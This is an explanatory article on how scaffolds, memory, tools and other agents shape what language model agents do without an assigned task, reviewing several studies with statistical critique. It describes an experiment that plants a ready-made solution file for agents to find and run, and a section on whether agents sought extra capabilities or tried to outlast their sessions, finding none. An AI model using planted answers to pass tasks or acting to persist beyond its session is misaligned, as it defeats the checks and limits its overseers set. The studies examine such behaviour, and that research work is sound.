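# How tools and other agents change what language model agents do on their own

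## What it means for a language model agent to act on its own

A language model agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop. The program calls the model, carries out the action named in the model's output, and includes the result in the next call. Most agents work on assigned tasks, such as repairing software or looking up an answer on the web. In a task-free condition, researchers keep the agent running without an assigned goal and record what it does. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran agents that had little more than a notebook, and Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026), in *Is this machine playing?*, ran agents that each controlled a body on a simulated island. What agents do without a task matters to people who deploy them because, as Szeider points out, agents at work also face idle periods, ambiguous tasks and error recovery, when their default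 tendencies may show.

### The agent loop

A language model runs only when a program calls it. It takes in text, produces text, and stops. An agent that is "awaiting instructions" therefore cannot form a plan or become bored between calls, because the model is not running.

The scaffold, which some developers call the "harness", is the program around the model. It consists of the loop, the prompts, the memory and the tools. A tool is an action that the scaffold lets the model call, such as writing a file, running code or sending a message. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *How tool use works*, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model outputs a structured request, other software executes it, and the result goes back into the conversation.

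The usual form of the loop comes from *ReAct* by Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022). At step t the agent receives an observation oₜ and takes an action aₜ. The context is everything so far, cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ), and the agent picks its action according to a policy π(aₜ | cₜ), which gives the probability of each action in that context. *ReAct* enlarges the set of actions A to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. An action from L, called a "thought", doesn't change the outside world or return an observation. It is only added to the context, so that cₜ₊₁ = (cₜ, thought), and it can influence later actions because the model reads it on later calls.

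Anthropic gives a short worked case in *How the agent loop works*, in which a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts:

1. The scaffold sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a command that runs the tests. The scaffold runs the command and gets a report of three failures.
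3. The scaffold calls the model again with the report added. The model outputs a request to read the source file and its test file, and the scaffold fetches both.
4. On the third call the model outputs an edit to the source file and a command to rerun the tests. All three pass.
5. On the fourth call the model outputs a sentence saying that the bug is fixed, and no tool call. The loop ends.

The interface to the model is stateless, so the program has to send the full conversation with each of these calls. A guide in the documentation of Deno, a platform for running JavaScript programs, describes the interface as stateless in a comment on its minimal loop.

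Nothing further happens after step 5, however long the program stays open, unless somebody supplies a continuation trigger, which is anything that makes the scaffold call the model again. Cloos and colleagues had the scaffold reply "Please don't stop. Just continue doing whatever you want to do." whenever the model ended its turn. In Szeider's loop, the text that ends one cycle becomes the input to the next. A timer or an incoming message can also serve as a trigger.

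Here, an agent acts "on its own" when nobody has chosen what it will do. Somebody still set it up to do something, and the words they used may well have pushed it in some direction. A message that says "please don't stop" makes it harder for the agent to stop, and a timer that wakes an agent with a list of unread mail more or less gives it an activity.

### Memory and resets

The context grows with every step because prompts, outputs and tool results all stay in it, and its length is limited. Agents on long jobs often reach the limit, so Anthropic introduced a memory tool in *Managing context on the Claude Developer Platform*. Another remedy is compaction, in which the scaffold replaces older history with a summary that leaves out some details. Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in a conversation may be lost, and advises developers to keep lasting rules in a file that the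 scaffold inserts into every request.

A more drastic remedy is a reset, in which the scaffold clears the context and starts a new session. Without persistent memory, meaning notes or files that survive the reset, "each new session begins with no memory of what came before", as Anthropic put it in a statement quoted by VentureBeat. Szeider's agents could write, read, list, search and delete named entries in a persistent store. The island agents lost their context every hour but kept a folder of files. At the start of each session, the scaffold put their full file of techniques and knowledge back into the prompt, along with only a one-sentence summary of each past event.

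Persistent memory complicates the idea of a task-free condition. Once an agent has written "next session: build a taller tower", its next session opens with something much like an assignment. Even a blank memory template can influence what agents do. The template used by Cloos and colleagues included instructions to label unverified beliefs as hypotheses and to note what would confirm or refute them. This is sensible advice for note-taking, but it also mildly encourages agents to run experiments.

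### What can vary in an environment

If the model stays the same, an environment can affect its behaviour by changing either the text that enters the context or what happens when the model outputs an action. Nine features of the environment affect behaviour in these ways, and experiments often combine several of them.

- The continuation trigger sets how often the scaffold calls the model, and with what words.
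- A disposition prompt is standing text that describes what the agent is like without naming a task. The island agents had a file that described them as naturally curious and easily bored. This falls short of an instruction, though an agent that takes the description seriously will not sit still.
- Persistent memory determines whether a project can outlast a session, and whether an early mistake does too.
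- The range of actions is the set of tools. The scaffold normally sends a description of each tool with the request, so a new tool is also new text, and the model reads it whether or not the agent ever uses the tool.
- Feedback from the world is information that the agent did not write itself. A notebook gives back what the agent put in. A simulator or a code interpreter can return a failed action or an error message, which may contradict what the agent expected.
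- A human who replies can approve, correct, or mention a new subject. Szeider's operator usually answered only when an agent wrote first, but an answer still puts a person's ideas into the context.
- Other agents send messages, make requests and set examples. In a homogeneous population they all run on one model, and in a mixed population on several.
- Scarcity means that something the agent needs can run out, for example food, money or computing budget. It can give an agent a reason to act even where no prompt states a goal.
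- An assigned task supplies a goal from outside. The interesting behaviour is then whatever the agent does beyond it.

### Measuring exploration and initiative

Exploration is activity that widens what the agent has tried or seen. The obvious way to measure it is to count distinct activities, places visited and tools used. Cloos and colleagues had a language model read each transcript, cut it into spans of at least five minutes, and give every span a label from a fixed list, such as building a tower, bowling or climbing a peak. They then plotted how many different labels each agent accumulated over time. They also mapped where each agent's body had been.

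These measures fail in different ways. A fixed list limits how much variety can be detected, as Cloos and colleagues acknowledge, and the five-minute minimum misses brief experiments. The labelling model can also misread a transcript. A map of positions avoids most of these problems because it comes straight from the simulator, but it will show little activity for an agent that stands in one spot inventing games. Cumulative counts can only go up, so a thirty-hour run is comparable with a ten-hour run only over the first ten hours. When Cloos and colleagues scored play across three Claude models, two of which had run for only ten hours, they used just the first ten hours of the third model's thirty-hour runs.

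An agent shows initiative when it starts an activity it was not instructed to do, including activity beyond an assigned task. One measure is the share of time an agent spends acting rather than resting. On the island, an agent could answer the automatic "continue" with a single full stop and take no action, and the labelling scheme had a category for such deliberate pauses. Szeider counted the messages agents sent to the operator and the operations they performed on memory. The message count measures initiative there because the operator was not supposed to start a conversation.

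Counts of unrequested actions need care, because the prompt may have asked for activity in general terms. Szeider's system prompt includes the words "you must proactively choose what to explore", so an agent that picks a subject is following an instruction to pick one, even though it chose which one. When the agent has an assigned task, the researcher has to decide which actions are part of it. Reading a test file is clearly part of fixing a test, but emailing the person who wrote the test may or may not be, so the count depends partly on the researcher's decision.

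An agent can also show initiative without exploring much, for example by starting the same unrequested activity every hour. An agent that visits all of a map because a user told it to is exploring, but not on its own initiative.

### Why two studies can differ for other reasons

Agents had a notebook in the notebook experiment and a body in the island experiment, but the two experiments also differed in their models, prompts, form of memory and length of runs. If the two groups behave differently, the body may not be the reason. Possible causes that change together are confounded, which means nobody can tell from the results which one made the difference.

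Yao and colleagues tested their agent loop with ablations, which repeat an experiment without one component to see what that component contributed. When they removed the thoughts from the worked examples in their prompts, performance fell, and they concluded that reasoning helped the agent act. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the method's success on tasks such as AlfWorld, a text game set in a household, to the close resemblance between the examples in the prompt and the problems the model had to solve. If that is right, most of the apparent benefit of the loop came from the prompt. An ablation tests only the component that researchers remove, so it can miss a more important one.

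The effect of a scaffold can also depend on the model. Anthropic reports in *Scaling Managed Agents* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to stop working on tasks too early as its context limit approached, so engineers added context resets to the scaffold. Claude Opus 4.5 did not have this tendency, and the resets were no longer useful. An experiment on resets would therefore have given different results for the two models. Models given the same tools may also differ in how much training they have had with them. According to *How tool use works*, Anthropic has trained Claude on thousands of successful runs with certain standard tools, and Claude calls these more reliably than custom tools that do the same job.

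The effect of other agents is especially hard to isolate. A second agent adds new text to the context, its messages can trigger the first agent to continue, and it may run on a different model. If agents in a group do more than solitary agents, the reason may just be that the scaffold called them more often. One could test this by giving the solitary agent the same number of calls, or by sending it messages of similar length from a script.

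A controlled comparison would change one feature of the environment while holding fixed the exact model version, its sampling settings, the system prompt, the wording and frequency of the trigger, the memory template, the starting state and the number of calls. It would also need several runs per condition, each a complete execution from the starting state, because a model can make different choices from the same start. When agents share a world, it makes sense to count runs rather than agents, because agents that have been talking to each other are not independent observations.

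Real designs only approximate this. Cloos and colleagues rightly varied the prompt and the model in separate experiments, but their prompt experiment removed the disposition file and simplified the rest of the system prompt at the same time, while leaving the memory templates in place. When they tested models from other companies, they also changed the coding assistant that served as the scaffold. Szeider kept the scaffold constant across six models, but the models ran with different sampling settings and output length limits.

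Testing every combination of features is impractical. Nine features with two settings each make 512 combinations, so running each one five times would take 2,560 runs. Cloos and colleagues estimate that all the runs in their paper, 54 long ones and a set of one-hour tests, cost about $8,000 in model calls. At a similar price per run, testing every combination would cost a few hundred thousand dollars for each new model.

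## Isolated agents with only a notebook and a message channel

Stefan Szeider, a computer scientist at TU Wien, published the notebook experiment in September 2025. He did 18 runs of ten cycles each, three for each of six models: Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, GPT-5 and o3 from OpenAI, Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and Grok 4 from xAI. All six came out between April and August 2025, so they are now more than a year old.

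Later accounts of the experiment differ from the paper on which models were used. Some name older versions, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Grok 3, and the slides of Szeider's lecture *What Do LLMs Do When Left Alone?* (2026) include a quote from a Haiku agent, although none of the six models was a Haiku model. The paper is the more reliable source because it gives a version date and settings for each model.

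Besides producing text, the agents could only use their memory store and write to the operator. After sending a message, an agent waited for the operator's reply. The agents had no web access and could not run code. Each cycle passed text to the next in a "reflection and plan" template. The scaffold compared these reflections and advised the agent when they became too similar, though this rarely happened within ten cycles.

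### A prompt that asks for exploration

Szeider describes the agents' behaviour as spontaneous, and the system prompt includes the sentence "You have no external task and can do what you want". But the prompt also tells the agent to choose something to explore, calls it "designed for continuous exploration" and says that all activity must originate from the agent. An agent that wrote the same short note ten times would be disobeying the prompt. These runs can't show whether a model would do anything without such a prompt.

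The prompt may also have supplied some of the topics. According to the prompt, the agent exists in cycles, its memories persist, and its last response in each cycle is a private note to itself. Several agents wrote essays on identity that drew on roughly these themes. One o3 agent set itself the objective "Build a rich knowledge base through continuous exploration", whose last two words come from the prompt. The paper's conclusion also describes the agents' reflecting and planning as spontaneous because all 18 did it. This is weak evidence of spontaneity, since the scaffold had a template for reflecting and planning.

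In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) analysed 750 runs in which ten models had a nearly empty folder and a short open-ended prompt such as "Do what you want." Only 16.0% of these runs produced a file or a self-chosen task. For Claude Sonnet 4, the one model that both studies used, the figure was 10.7% of 75 runs, whereas all three of Szeider's Sonnet agents pursued a project of some kind. The comparison is rough because the folder agents had file tools, no operator, and an action that ended the run, and the rules for counting a "product" might have missed some of what Szeider's agents wrote in their notebooks. Still, it suggests that much of the steady activity in the notebook experiment came from a prompt that demanded activity and a loop that the agents could not end.

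### Three patterns of activity

Szeider sorted the runs into three groups. In "systematic production" (seven runs), the agent gave itself a project and worked through it. In "methodological self-inquiry" (four runs), it formed hypotheses about its own behaviour and tried to test them. In "recursive conceptualization" (seven runs), it wrote philosophy about its own nature.

The o3 agent with the knowledge base is his example of systematic production. In its first two cycles, it chose to study ant colonies and outlined how they had inspired route-finding algorithms, in which simulated ants leave a "pheromone" on good routes that later ants tend to follow. In cycles 3 to 5, the agent proposed a negative pheromone to mark bad routes and wrote pseudocode that divided a route's attractiveness by (1 + τₙ^γ), where τₙ is the amount of negative pheromone and γ sets how strongly it repels. The agent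 noted with approval that this formula avoids division by zero.

In cycles 6 and 7 it analysed a toy case with two routes and derived update equations and stability conditions. It also connected the idea to reward shaping, a reinforcement learning technique that adds hints to the reward a system receives. In cycles 8 and 9 it planned a grid-world experiment and wrote a Python script, which it had no way to run. So in cycle 10 it traced through the script in text, predicted that the negative pheromone would reduce failures, and found four bugs, including a possible division by zero.

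This work is coherent, and more than one would expect from a program with a notebook. But nothing outside the agent tested it. The same model invented the method and predicted that it would reduce failures, and it had no simulator that could show the prediction was wrong.

A Gemini agent illustrates methodological self-inquiry. It first asked the operator what the agent's purpose was. The operator said the aim was to see "what emerges when an agent has freedom" to investigate whatever interests it. The agent then chose "emergence" as its first topic, wrote a definition, and got the operator's approval for it. In cycles 3 to 5 it asked for and received examples of emergence, and compared its own situation to consciousness arising from neurons. It also asked about its environment, and concluded from the answer that its world consisted of information.

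By cycles 6 and 7, the agent had combined these notes into a description of itself and set out to test whether it could predict its own behaviour. It predicted that its first action in cycle 9 would be to message the operator about predictability in complex systems, but it read its self-description instead. It called this a "fascinating result" and attributed it to an inclination to consult itself before acting. In cycle 10, it revised the experiment to predict only the kind of action, and guessed that the next one would involve memory rather than a message.

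This is a weak experiment on self-knowledge. The agent could have made the prediction true by sending the message, and it explained the failure only after seeing it. The revised prediction was also much easier to satisfy, because the agent had only two kinds of action to choose from. The agent did at least record the failed prediction as a failure.

Szeider's example of recursive conceptualization is an Opus agent that wrote in its first cycle, "I'm simultaneously the experiment and the experimenter." It started with the Ship of Theseus, the puzzle of whether a ship remains the same ship after every plank has been replaced, and concluded that its own identity was a process, like a jazz improvisation. It then moved to the Game of Life, a grid of cells in which simple rules produce complicated patterns, and to Gödel's incompleteness theorems, on the limits of formal mathematical systems. When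 the operator questioned whether Gödel was relevant, the agent conceded that it tended to make "aesthetic rather than rigorous connections" and turned to scientific theories.

In cycles 5 to 7 these were integrated information theory, which tries to measure consciousness, and chaos theory, which the agent used to explain why choices might feel free. In the last three cycles it turned to the biological idea of an umwelt, the world as a particular organism perceives it. It also asked the operator about the "win condition" of their interaction. The operator replied that this was not an infinite game, "since I'm mortal", and the agent finished by arguing that being finite creates meaning.

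The groups overlap. One Opus agent turned to empirical theories halfway through its run. Another ran experiments on forgetting, but its run counts as conceptualization. A Grok agent that built a simulation of emotions counts as production, although Szeider notes its philosophical undertones. The paper does not describe criteria fixed in advance or independent readers who sorted the runs without knowing which model produced them.

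He later had six models classify the 18 transcripts. Their labels matched his in 97.6% of classifications for production and 85.7% for conceptualization, but in only 45.8% (11 of 24) for the four self-inquiry runs, which they often labeled conceptualization. Agents that build things seem fairly easy to tell from agents that examine themselves, but testing hypotheses about oneself seems harder to tell from philosophizing about oneself.

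### Differences between models

All six runs of the OpenAI models showed systematic production, and all three Opus runs showed recursive conceptualization. The table lists these patterns alongside the per-run averages that Szeider reports.

| Model | Patterns in three runs | Messages to operator | Memory operations | Memory entries at end | Characters written to memory |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
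| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 self-inquiry, 1 conceptualization | 8.3 | 30.7 | 23.3 | 13,600 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 3 conceptualization | 7.7 | 38.7 | 31.7 | 22,000 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1 self-inquiry, 2 conceptualization | 5.3 | 32.0 | 14.7 | 11,600 |
| GPT-5 | 3 production | 2.3 | 34.7 | 20.7 | 22,800 |
| Grok 4 | 1 of each | 2.0 | 16.0 | 5.7 | 2,300 |
| o3 | 3 production | 0.7 | 20.3 | 10.7 | 19,300 |

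The number of messages an agent sent is a better indicator of which pattern it followed than the amount it wrote to memory. Opus and GPT-5 wrote nearly the same amount to memory, though Opus wrote philosophy and GPT-5 wrote project plans. Totals calculated from the averages show 79 messages, of which the two Claude models sent 48 and the two OpenAI models sent nine. Agents that assign themselves engineering projects apparently have less to ask.

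Chance is unlikely to explain why all six OpenAI runs were labeled production. If the seven production labels had been assigned to the 18 runs at random, the probability of this would be about 0.0004, since only 12 of the 31,824 ways to choose seven runs include all six. Grouping the runs by company after seeing the results makes this probability somewhat too low, but there are not enough plausible groupings to account for the result. Opus's three runs were all labeled conceptualization, which has a probability of 0.04 by the same calculation. That is unremarkable, because any of six models might have shown such a streak.

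Szeider calls some of the models "deterministic", but three runs are too few to support that. A model that follows a pattern with probability p in each run will follow it in all three with probability p³, which is 5% when p is about 0.37. So three matching runs are compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a model that follows the pattern little more than a third of the time.

The sampling settings make the matching runs even less informative. Temperature controls how much randomness enters a model's choice of each word, and low temperatures tend to make repeated runs alike. All the reported temperatures were between 0 and 0.2. But Grok produced all three patterns at a temperature of 0, so the setting did not force runs to agree.

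Larger samples support the claim that models differ. Kozachek and Srivastava ran each combination of model and prompt 25 times in the nearly empty folder, at a temperature of 0.7. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in about a tenth of its open-ended runs, GPT-4.1-mini in none, and Apertus-8B, a small open model, in 98.7%. In their related runs with realistic office records, behaviour varied more between models than between prompts.

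Szeider argues that the most plausible source of the agents' self-referential writing is their training on human-written text, and that the writing is not evidence of self-awareness. He attributes the behaviour of GPT-5 and o3 to a training bias towards completing tasks and producing deliverables, and suggests that Opus may be optimized for abstract reasoning. These explanations are reasonable, but the experiment doesn't test them. All these models learned from a great deal of human text, so human text in general cannot explain why they differ. The differences must come from something that varies between the models, such as the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant, and the companies do not publish enough about that training for an outsider to check.

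Having only a notebook may also make agents more contemplative. In *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026), 20 models each wrote 20 essays on any topic they liked. Another model labelled 336 of the 400 essays "contemplative", and memory was the most common subject. The models chose more varied activities once they had tools. If language models mostly write meditations on memory and attention when they can write freely, an agent with only its own text to work from will often do something similar, and some of its apparent self-examination may just be a default genre. GPT-5 and o3 are counterexamples, since they had the same notebook and filled it with plans.

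### The effect of a human who replies

The operator's replies were few, and Szeider describes them as minimal, but they contained a lot of content. In the Gemini run, the operator stated the purpose of the experiment, gave examples, approved a definition, and used the phrase "what emerges" just before the agent chose emergence as its topic. The agent might well have chosen it anyway, since emergence also came up in the o3 and Opus runs. In the Opus run, a single objection from the operator ended the discussion of Gödel, and the conclusion came from the operator's remark about mortality.

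Szeider later repeated the experiment with operator messages disabled, again with 18 runs of the same models. All of the runs fell into systematic production or recursive conceptualization, and none showed methodological self-inquiry. He concluded that self-inquiry depends on dialogue with the operator. The published paper contains only the original 18 runs, and the slides of his 2026 lecture also omit the replication. He describes it in only a few sentences and does not say which runs ended up in which group.

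Four runs out of 18 against none out of 18 sounds like a clear difference. Fisher's exact test measures how surprising it would be if the message channel made no difference. Across both experiments there are 36 runs, four of them self-inquiry. If those four had landed at random, the probability that all of them would fall in the original 18 is

C(18,4) / C(36,4) = 3,060 / 58,905 ≈ 0.052,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. A two-sided test also counts the equally unlikely result in the other direction, all four in the replication, which gives p ≈ 0.10. Comparing each model only with itself gives the same answer. The usual threshold is 0.05, so the result is suggestive and no more. Another 18 runs without messages would help a good deal: if none of those showed self-inquiry either, p would drop to about 0.01.

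The self-inquiry label is also unreliable. When other models classified the four original self-inquiry runs, they agreed with the label less than half the time. If self-inquiry was just as common in the replication, and whoever sorted those runs recognized it at the same rate, they would still miss all four runs about 9% of the time. Some of the disappearance could therefore be due to misclassification.

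It is also odd that only self-inquiry disappeared. Self-inquiry agents had sent an average of 6.8 messages per run, conceptualization agents 6.1, and production agents 1.3. If agents needed the operator in proportion to how many messages they sent, conceptualization should have declined nearly as much.

There is still a plausible mechanism. An agent that tests hypotheses needs something to test them against, and in this environment the operator was the only source of information that the agent had not written or been trained on. The Gemini agent's failed prediction was about sending a message, so it could not have run that experiment without the channel. An agent writing a philosophical essay can continue without new data. Self-inquiry would then be sensitive to outside feedback, and the human would matter mainly because no other source of feedback was available.

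However, disabling messages removes an action, the prospect of a reader, and possibly the tool's description, along with the operator's replies. One could separate these effects by keeping the channel open and having a script answer every message with "Received." This would test whether the channel alone can sustain self-inquiry, without the content of the operator's replies.

### What agents say about their own states

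The agents often described feelings. The Gemini agent reported a "sense of accomplishment" after its opening exchange with the operator. To see how far models agree about such descriptions, Szeider added an eleventh cycle in which he asked each agent to rate its own experience from 1 (none) to 10 (comparable to a mature human's). He then swapped in a different model and asked again, so that the new model rated another model's history as its own. Six models each rated all 18 histories, giving 108 ratings.

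GPT-5, o3 and Grok gave their own histories 1.0 on average, Opus gave 5.3, and Gemini and Sonnet gave 8.3. Ratings of a single history could range from 1 to 9 depending on the rater, and the correlation between raters was only 0.23. Grok rated itself 1.0 on its own histories but 9.3 when it inherited Sonnet's. Averaged over all six raters, Sonnet's histories scored 7.1 and o3's scored 2.4. An agent's statement about its inner life can therefore change completely with the model or with what is already in the context.

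Even a tool's description can have this effect. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, ran four models in a similar loop on an impossible task, submitting a form that was rejected each time for a new reason. With each tool call, the agent had to rate how unpleasant its state was from 1 to 7. One tool was described as resetting the agent's "internal processing state" but only returned a reassuring message. After agents used it, their ratings fell by an average of 1.17 points, although no run succeeded. A neutral tool that checked the system's status had a smaller effect in every model.

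Szeider then tested the tool's description separately from its reply. The soothing description with a neutral reply lowered the ratings by 1.29 points, as much as the full version did. So a tool's description can change what an agent later reports, even when the tool has no function. He leaves open whether the same holds for unprompted remarks, since these agents had to give a rating on every call. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat the notebook agents' feelings as an explanation of what they did next.

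### What no agent did

No agent in the 18 runs asked for more capabilities, complained about its tools, or tried to persist beyond the end of its session. Szeider suggests that current models may treat the limits of their environment as given and explore within them. The o3 agent, for example, wrote a script it could not run and traced through it by hand without asking for a way to run it.

An absence in 18 runs still allows a fairly high true rate. If an agent asks for more capabilities with probability p in each run, the chance of seeing no such request in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that leaves at least a 5% chance of seeing none is

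p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 18 this bound is about 15%, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as one run in seven. The bound also assumes that all 18 runs come from a single population, which is doubtful when the models differ so much. For any one model n is 3, and the bound rises to about 63%. Three runs in which Opus didn't ask for more tools therefore can't rule out that it would ask in more than half of its runs.

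The environment also gave the agents few opportunities to show these behaviours. The obvious way to request a capability was to message the operator, and o3 sent two messages in three runs. The agents had no network to reach and no file system to copy anything into, and every agent's prompt already included a promise that its memories would persist. The replication doubles the number of runs but adds almost no evidence on this point, because its agents had nobody to ask.

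## Single agents with files, code and web access

The o3 agent in Szeider's notebook experiment could have found out in seconds whether its script worked if it had had a code interpreter. Files, code and web search give an agent information it didn't write and let it produce something other than notes. It is less clear whether they make a single agent do more on its own.

### An agent that has to invent its own tasks

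Nachkov, Wang and Van Gool (2025), in *LLM Agents Beyond Utility*, built an agent whose scaffold requires it to set itself tasks. It ran on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and it could run code and list, read and write files. Each cycle has four steps:

1. A user may type a request or a comment, or nothing at all.
2. The scaffold reminds the model to generate a task, and the model writes one in a format that the program can extract. If the user supplied a task, the agent may refine or replace it.
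3. The agent works on the task in the usual loop, planning, writing code and reading the output.
4. The agent saves what it wants to keep in a file. The scaffold clears everything else before the next cycle.

The system prompt encourages the agent to be curious, much like the disposition file that Cloos and colleagues gave their island agents. It also tells the agent to read and summarize the files around it and to write down its progress.

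When it had no user requests, the agent wrote small utilities: a calculator, a temperature converter, a password generator, and programs that check for leap years, palindromes and prime numbers. It also wrote several that look for perfect and square numbers. It could have attempted anything that code and a folder allow, but it chose beginners' programming exercises, which it solved well. Nachkov and colleagues point out that such exercises are common in training data and that the model was probably never trained to generate tasks.

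The agent also repeated tasks. The model doesn't change between cycles, so if the memory file has no record of the last task, the next cycle starts from nearly the same context and is likely to produce the same task again. Sometimes the agent failed to record that it had finished a task, and sometimes it saved the result without the task. Encouraging it to save the task, action and outcome together produced the most varied tasks. When a user asked for more novelty, the agent adjusted in the next cycle, but it didn't save the advice and soon lost it.

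The agent had file tools but listed and read files only if the system prompt encouraged this, and then it often got stuck rereading the same files.

The agent also failed to recognize itself in its own source code, which was in the folder where it ran. When a user asked which prompt template "the agent" used, it found the main program and followed it to the right file. When a user asked about "you" instead, it did not connect the question with the code. Nachkov and colleagues conclude that it cannot form a representation of itself. A simpler explanation is that "the agent", unlike "you", hints at where to look.

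These observations are qualitative. Nachkov and colleagues don't report how many cycles they ran or how often tasks repeated. They also used only one small model, and a larger model with the same tools might have chosen more ambitious tasks.

### How Voyager chose its next goal

The older system in *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had more success with self-generated tasks, partly because its scaffold handled more of the process. GPT-4 wrote programs to play Minecraft, a game without a fixed goal in which players gather materials and make tools.

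A separate call to GPT-4, the "automatic curriculum", proposed each new task. Its prompt included the aim to "discover as many diverse things as possible" and a warning against tasks that were too hard. It also listed the agent's possessions, health and surroundings, the tasks it had completed or failed, and a cheaper model's questions and answers about the agent's situation. An agent in a desert could therefore get a task involving sand or cactus before one involving iron.

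GPT-4 then wrote a program for the task. The scaffold ran it and returned any errors and messages from the game, such as "I need: 2 more planks". Another GPT-4 call checked whether the task had succeeded. If it had, the scaffold saved the program in a library for later use. If the agent was still stuck after four rounds, the scaffold got a different task from the curriculum.

Voyager found 63 different items in 160 rounds of prompting, 3.3 times as many as the agents that Wang and colleagues compared it with. When they replaced its automatic curriculum with a random one, the number of items fell by 93%. A curriculum that people wrote also did worse than the automatic one. Removing the check on whether a task had succeeded reduced the number of items by 73%.

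The agent in this ablation still received tasks, but in a random order, though people sometimes describe the ablation as removing the curriculum. Many of the tasks were impossible when assigned because the agent lacked the materials or tools. The ablation therefore shows that the order of tasks matters a great deal, but it doesn't show what GPT-4 would have done if nothing had proposed tasks. Two of the comparison agents, built on the methods ReAct and Reflexion, are closer to that case. They had the broad goal of exploring and no curriculum, and they made little progress. They also lacked the library of saved programs, so the missing curriculum may not be the only reason.

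The researchers chose Voyager's aim, and its scaffold prompted the model for a new task each time, so its exploration is not really initiative in the sense used here. But its design suggests a remedy for the repetition that Nachkov and colleagues saw. Voyager's scaffold automatically put the list of completed and failed tasks into the curriculum's prompt, whereas their agent had to decide to save that information. This is probably an important reason Voyager kept finding new things, although GPT-4 was also a much stronger model and Minecraft has a built-in progression from wooden tools to diamond ones.

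Later systems have used other rules for choosing tasks. According to *DAEDALUS* (2026), earlier methods that build an agent's memory from self-generated tasks mainly favour tasks that are feasible or cover more of the environment. DAEDALUS instead looks for tasks the agent fails at but can learn. In all of these systems, a rule written by a researcher heavily influences what the agent explores.

### The same tools with more to read

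Perhaps agents do little with file tools because their folders contain little of interest. Kozachek and Srivastava tested this by running the same ten models in four folders of public-service records, such as the proposals and budgets for a round of city spending, instead of a nearly empty folder. The records included unfinished work, such as reviews awaiting a decision and gaps in the data. With the same prompts and tools as before, the agents could list, read and write files, run Python in a restricted interpreter, or end the run.

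| Open-ended runs, first 50 steps | Nearly empty folder | Folder of records |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Runs that produced a file or a self-chosen task | 16.0% | 18.7% |
| Runs in which the agent stated that it needed an instruction | 1.2% | 32.4% |
| Steps per run spent rereading files | 13.9 | 17.7 |
| Steps per run spent on reflection | 1.97 | 2.91 |
| Steps per run spent testing the limits of the environment | 0.87 | 0.34 |

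The agents opened the records in 96.9% of the open-ended runs, but the small rise in production could easily be chance (p = 0.11). They mostly read and reread, and running code made up only 3.0% of all steps, even counting the runs with an explicit task. In a typical run, Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, listed directories 36 times in 50 steps and created four empty directories and three placeholder files.

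The effect of records differed between models. Claude Sonnet 4 produced something in 32.2% of its runs with records, up from 10.7% without them, while the small models Llama and Apertus produced less with records than without them. The production rate misses some of Claude's work because the scheme gives each step only one label, and some steps that wrote files got a label other than production. About half of Claude's runs with records ended with files that had checkable content from the records. In 37.2% of runs the files were accurate, and in another 13.3% at least one file contradicted the records.

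Claude Sonnet 4.5, a newer model, did far more with similar tools. Given the prompt "Have a look at the files and see what needs doing.", it worked on at least one piece of unfinished business in 87% of its runs, compared with 3.1% for the other nine models. Kozachek and Srivastava ran it through a different scaffold, Anthropic's Claude Code, which may explain part of the difference. Still, the passivity of the older and smaller models seems a poor guide to what current ones would do.

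The agents that were waiting for an instruction had no way to ask for one. With a message channel, some would presumably have asked instead of staying inactive. But a missing task doesn't always stop an agent. *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents* (2026) replaced the task description with "xxxx" partway through household, science and shopping tasks, leaving the history and the available actions in place. In some responses, the agent explicitly acknowledged that the task was missing and continued anyway. A history and a list of possible actions can evidently be enough to keep an agent acting, so activity alone is weak evidence that it has set itself a goal.

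### Adding a single tool

In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) directly tested the effect of adding a tool, though their agents had assigned tasks. To study "environmental curiosity", or whether agents investigate useful things they were not looking for, the researchers planted a complete solution to each task in the agent's environment. For software and command-line tasks, the solution was a file called solution.sh in the working directory. For AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday chores in simulated apps, it was available through a command documented as one that "returns the complete solution to this task".

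They recorded how often the solution appeared in the agent's context (discovery) and how often the agent opened, ran or called it (interaction). With n attempts at a task, of which c include an interaction, the probability of at least one interaction among k randomly chosen attempts is

1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k),

which they then average over tasks. For k = 1 this is just the fraction c/n. They used ten attempts per task.

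The agents usually discovered the solution but often ignored it. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, they discovered it in 79–81% of attempts and interacted with it in 37–50%. On AppWorld, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b saw the documentation in 97.54% of attempts but used the command in 0.53%.

Engländer and colleagues compared agents that had bash, a command line, with agents that also had a dedicated text editor. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix problems in real software. They tested two models with two scaffolds each, giving four comparisons. In all four, adding the editor increased the share of tasks solved and made agents less likely to interact with a solution they had discovered. Agents with the editor still usually saw the solution, as the discovery rate stayed above 87.9% throughout.

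Engländer and colleagues write that restricting agents to bash roughly doubles interaction, but the effect varied quite a bit. For one model, a version of Cohere's Command A that they had fine-tuned on software tasks, the editor reduced interaction after discovery by 13.7% to 48.3%, so removing it would multiply interaction by 1.2 to 1.9. When agents did interact with the solution, they did so at a median step of 15 without the editor and 18 with it. Both are early in the run, which suggests that the editor prevents investigation more than it delays it.

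Bash can already edit files, so the editor did not let the agents do anything new in their environment. It only added a description to the prompt and a convenient way to edit. Engländer and colleagues conjecture that agents with a dedicated editor fall back on habits they learned with such tools and skip exploring their environment. The fine-tuning data for the Command A model contained no use of this editor, so any such habit would have to come from earlier training. One could test the conjecture by giving the editor an unfamiliar name and format, or by adding an equally long description of an irrelevant tool.

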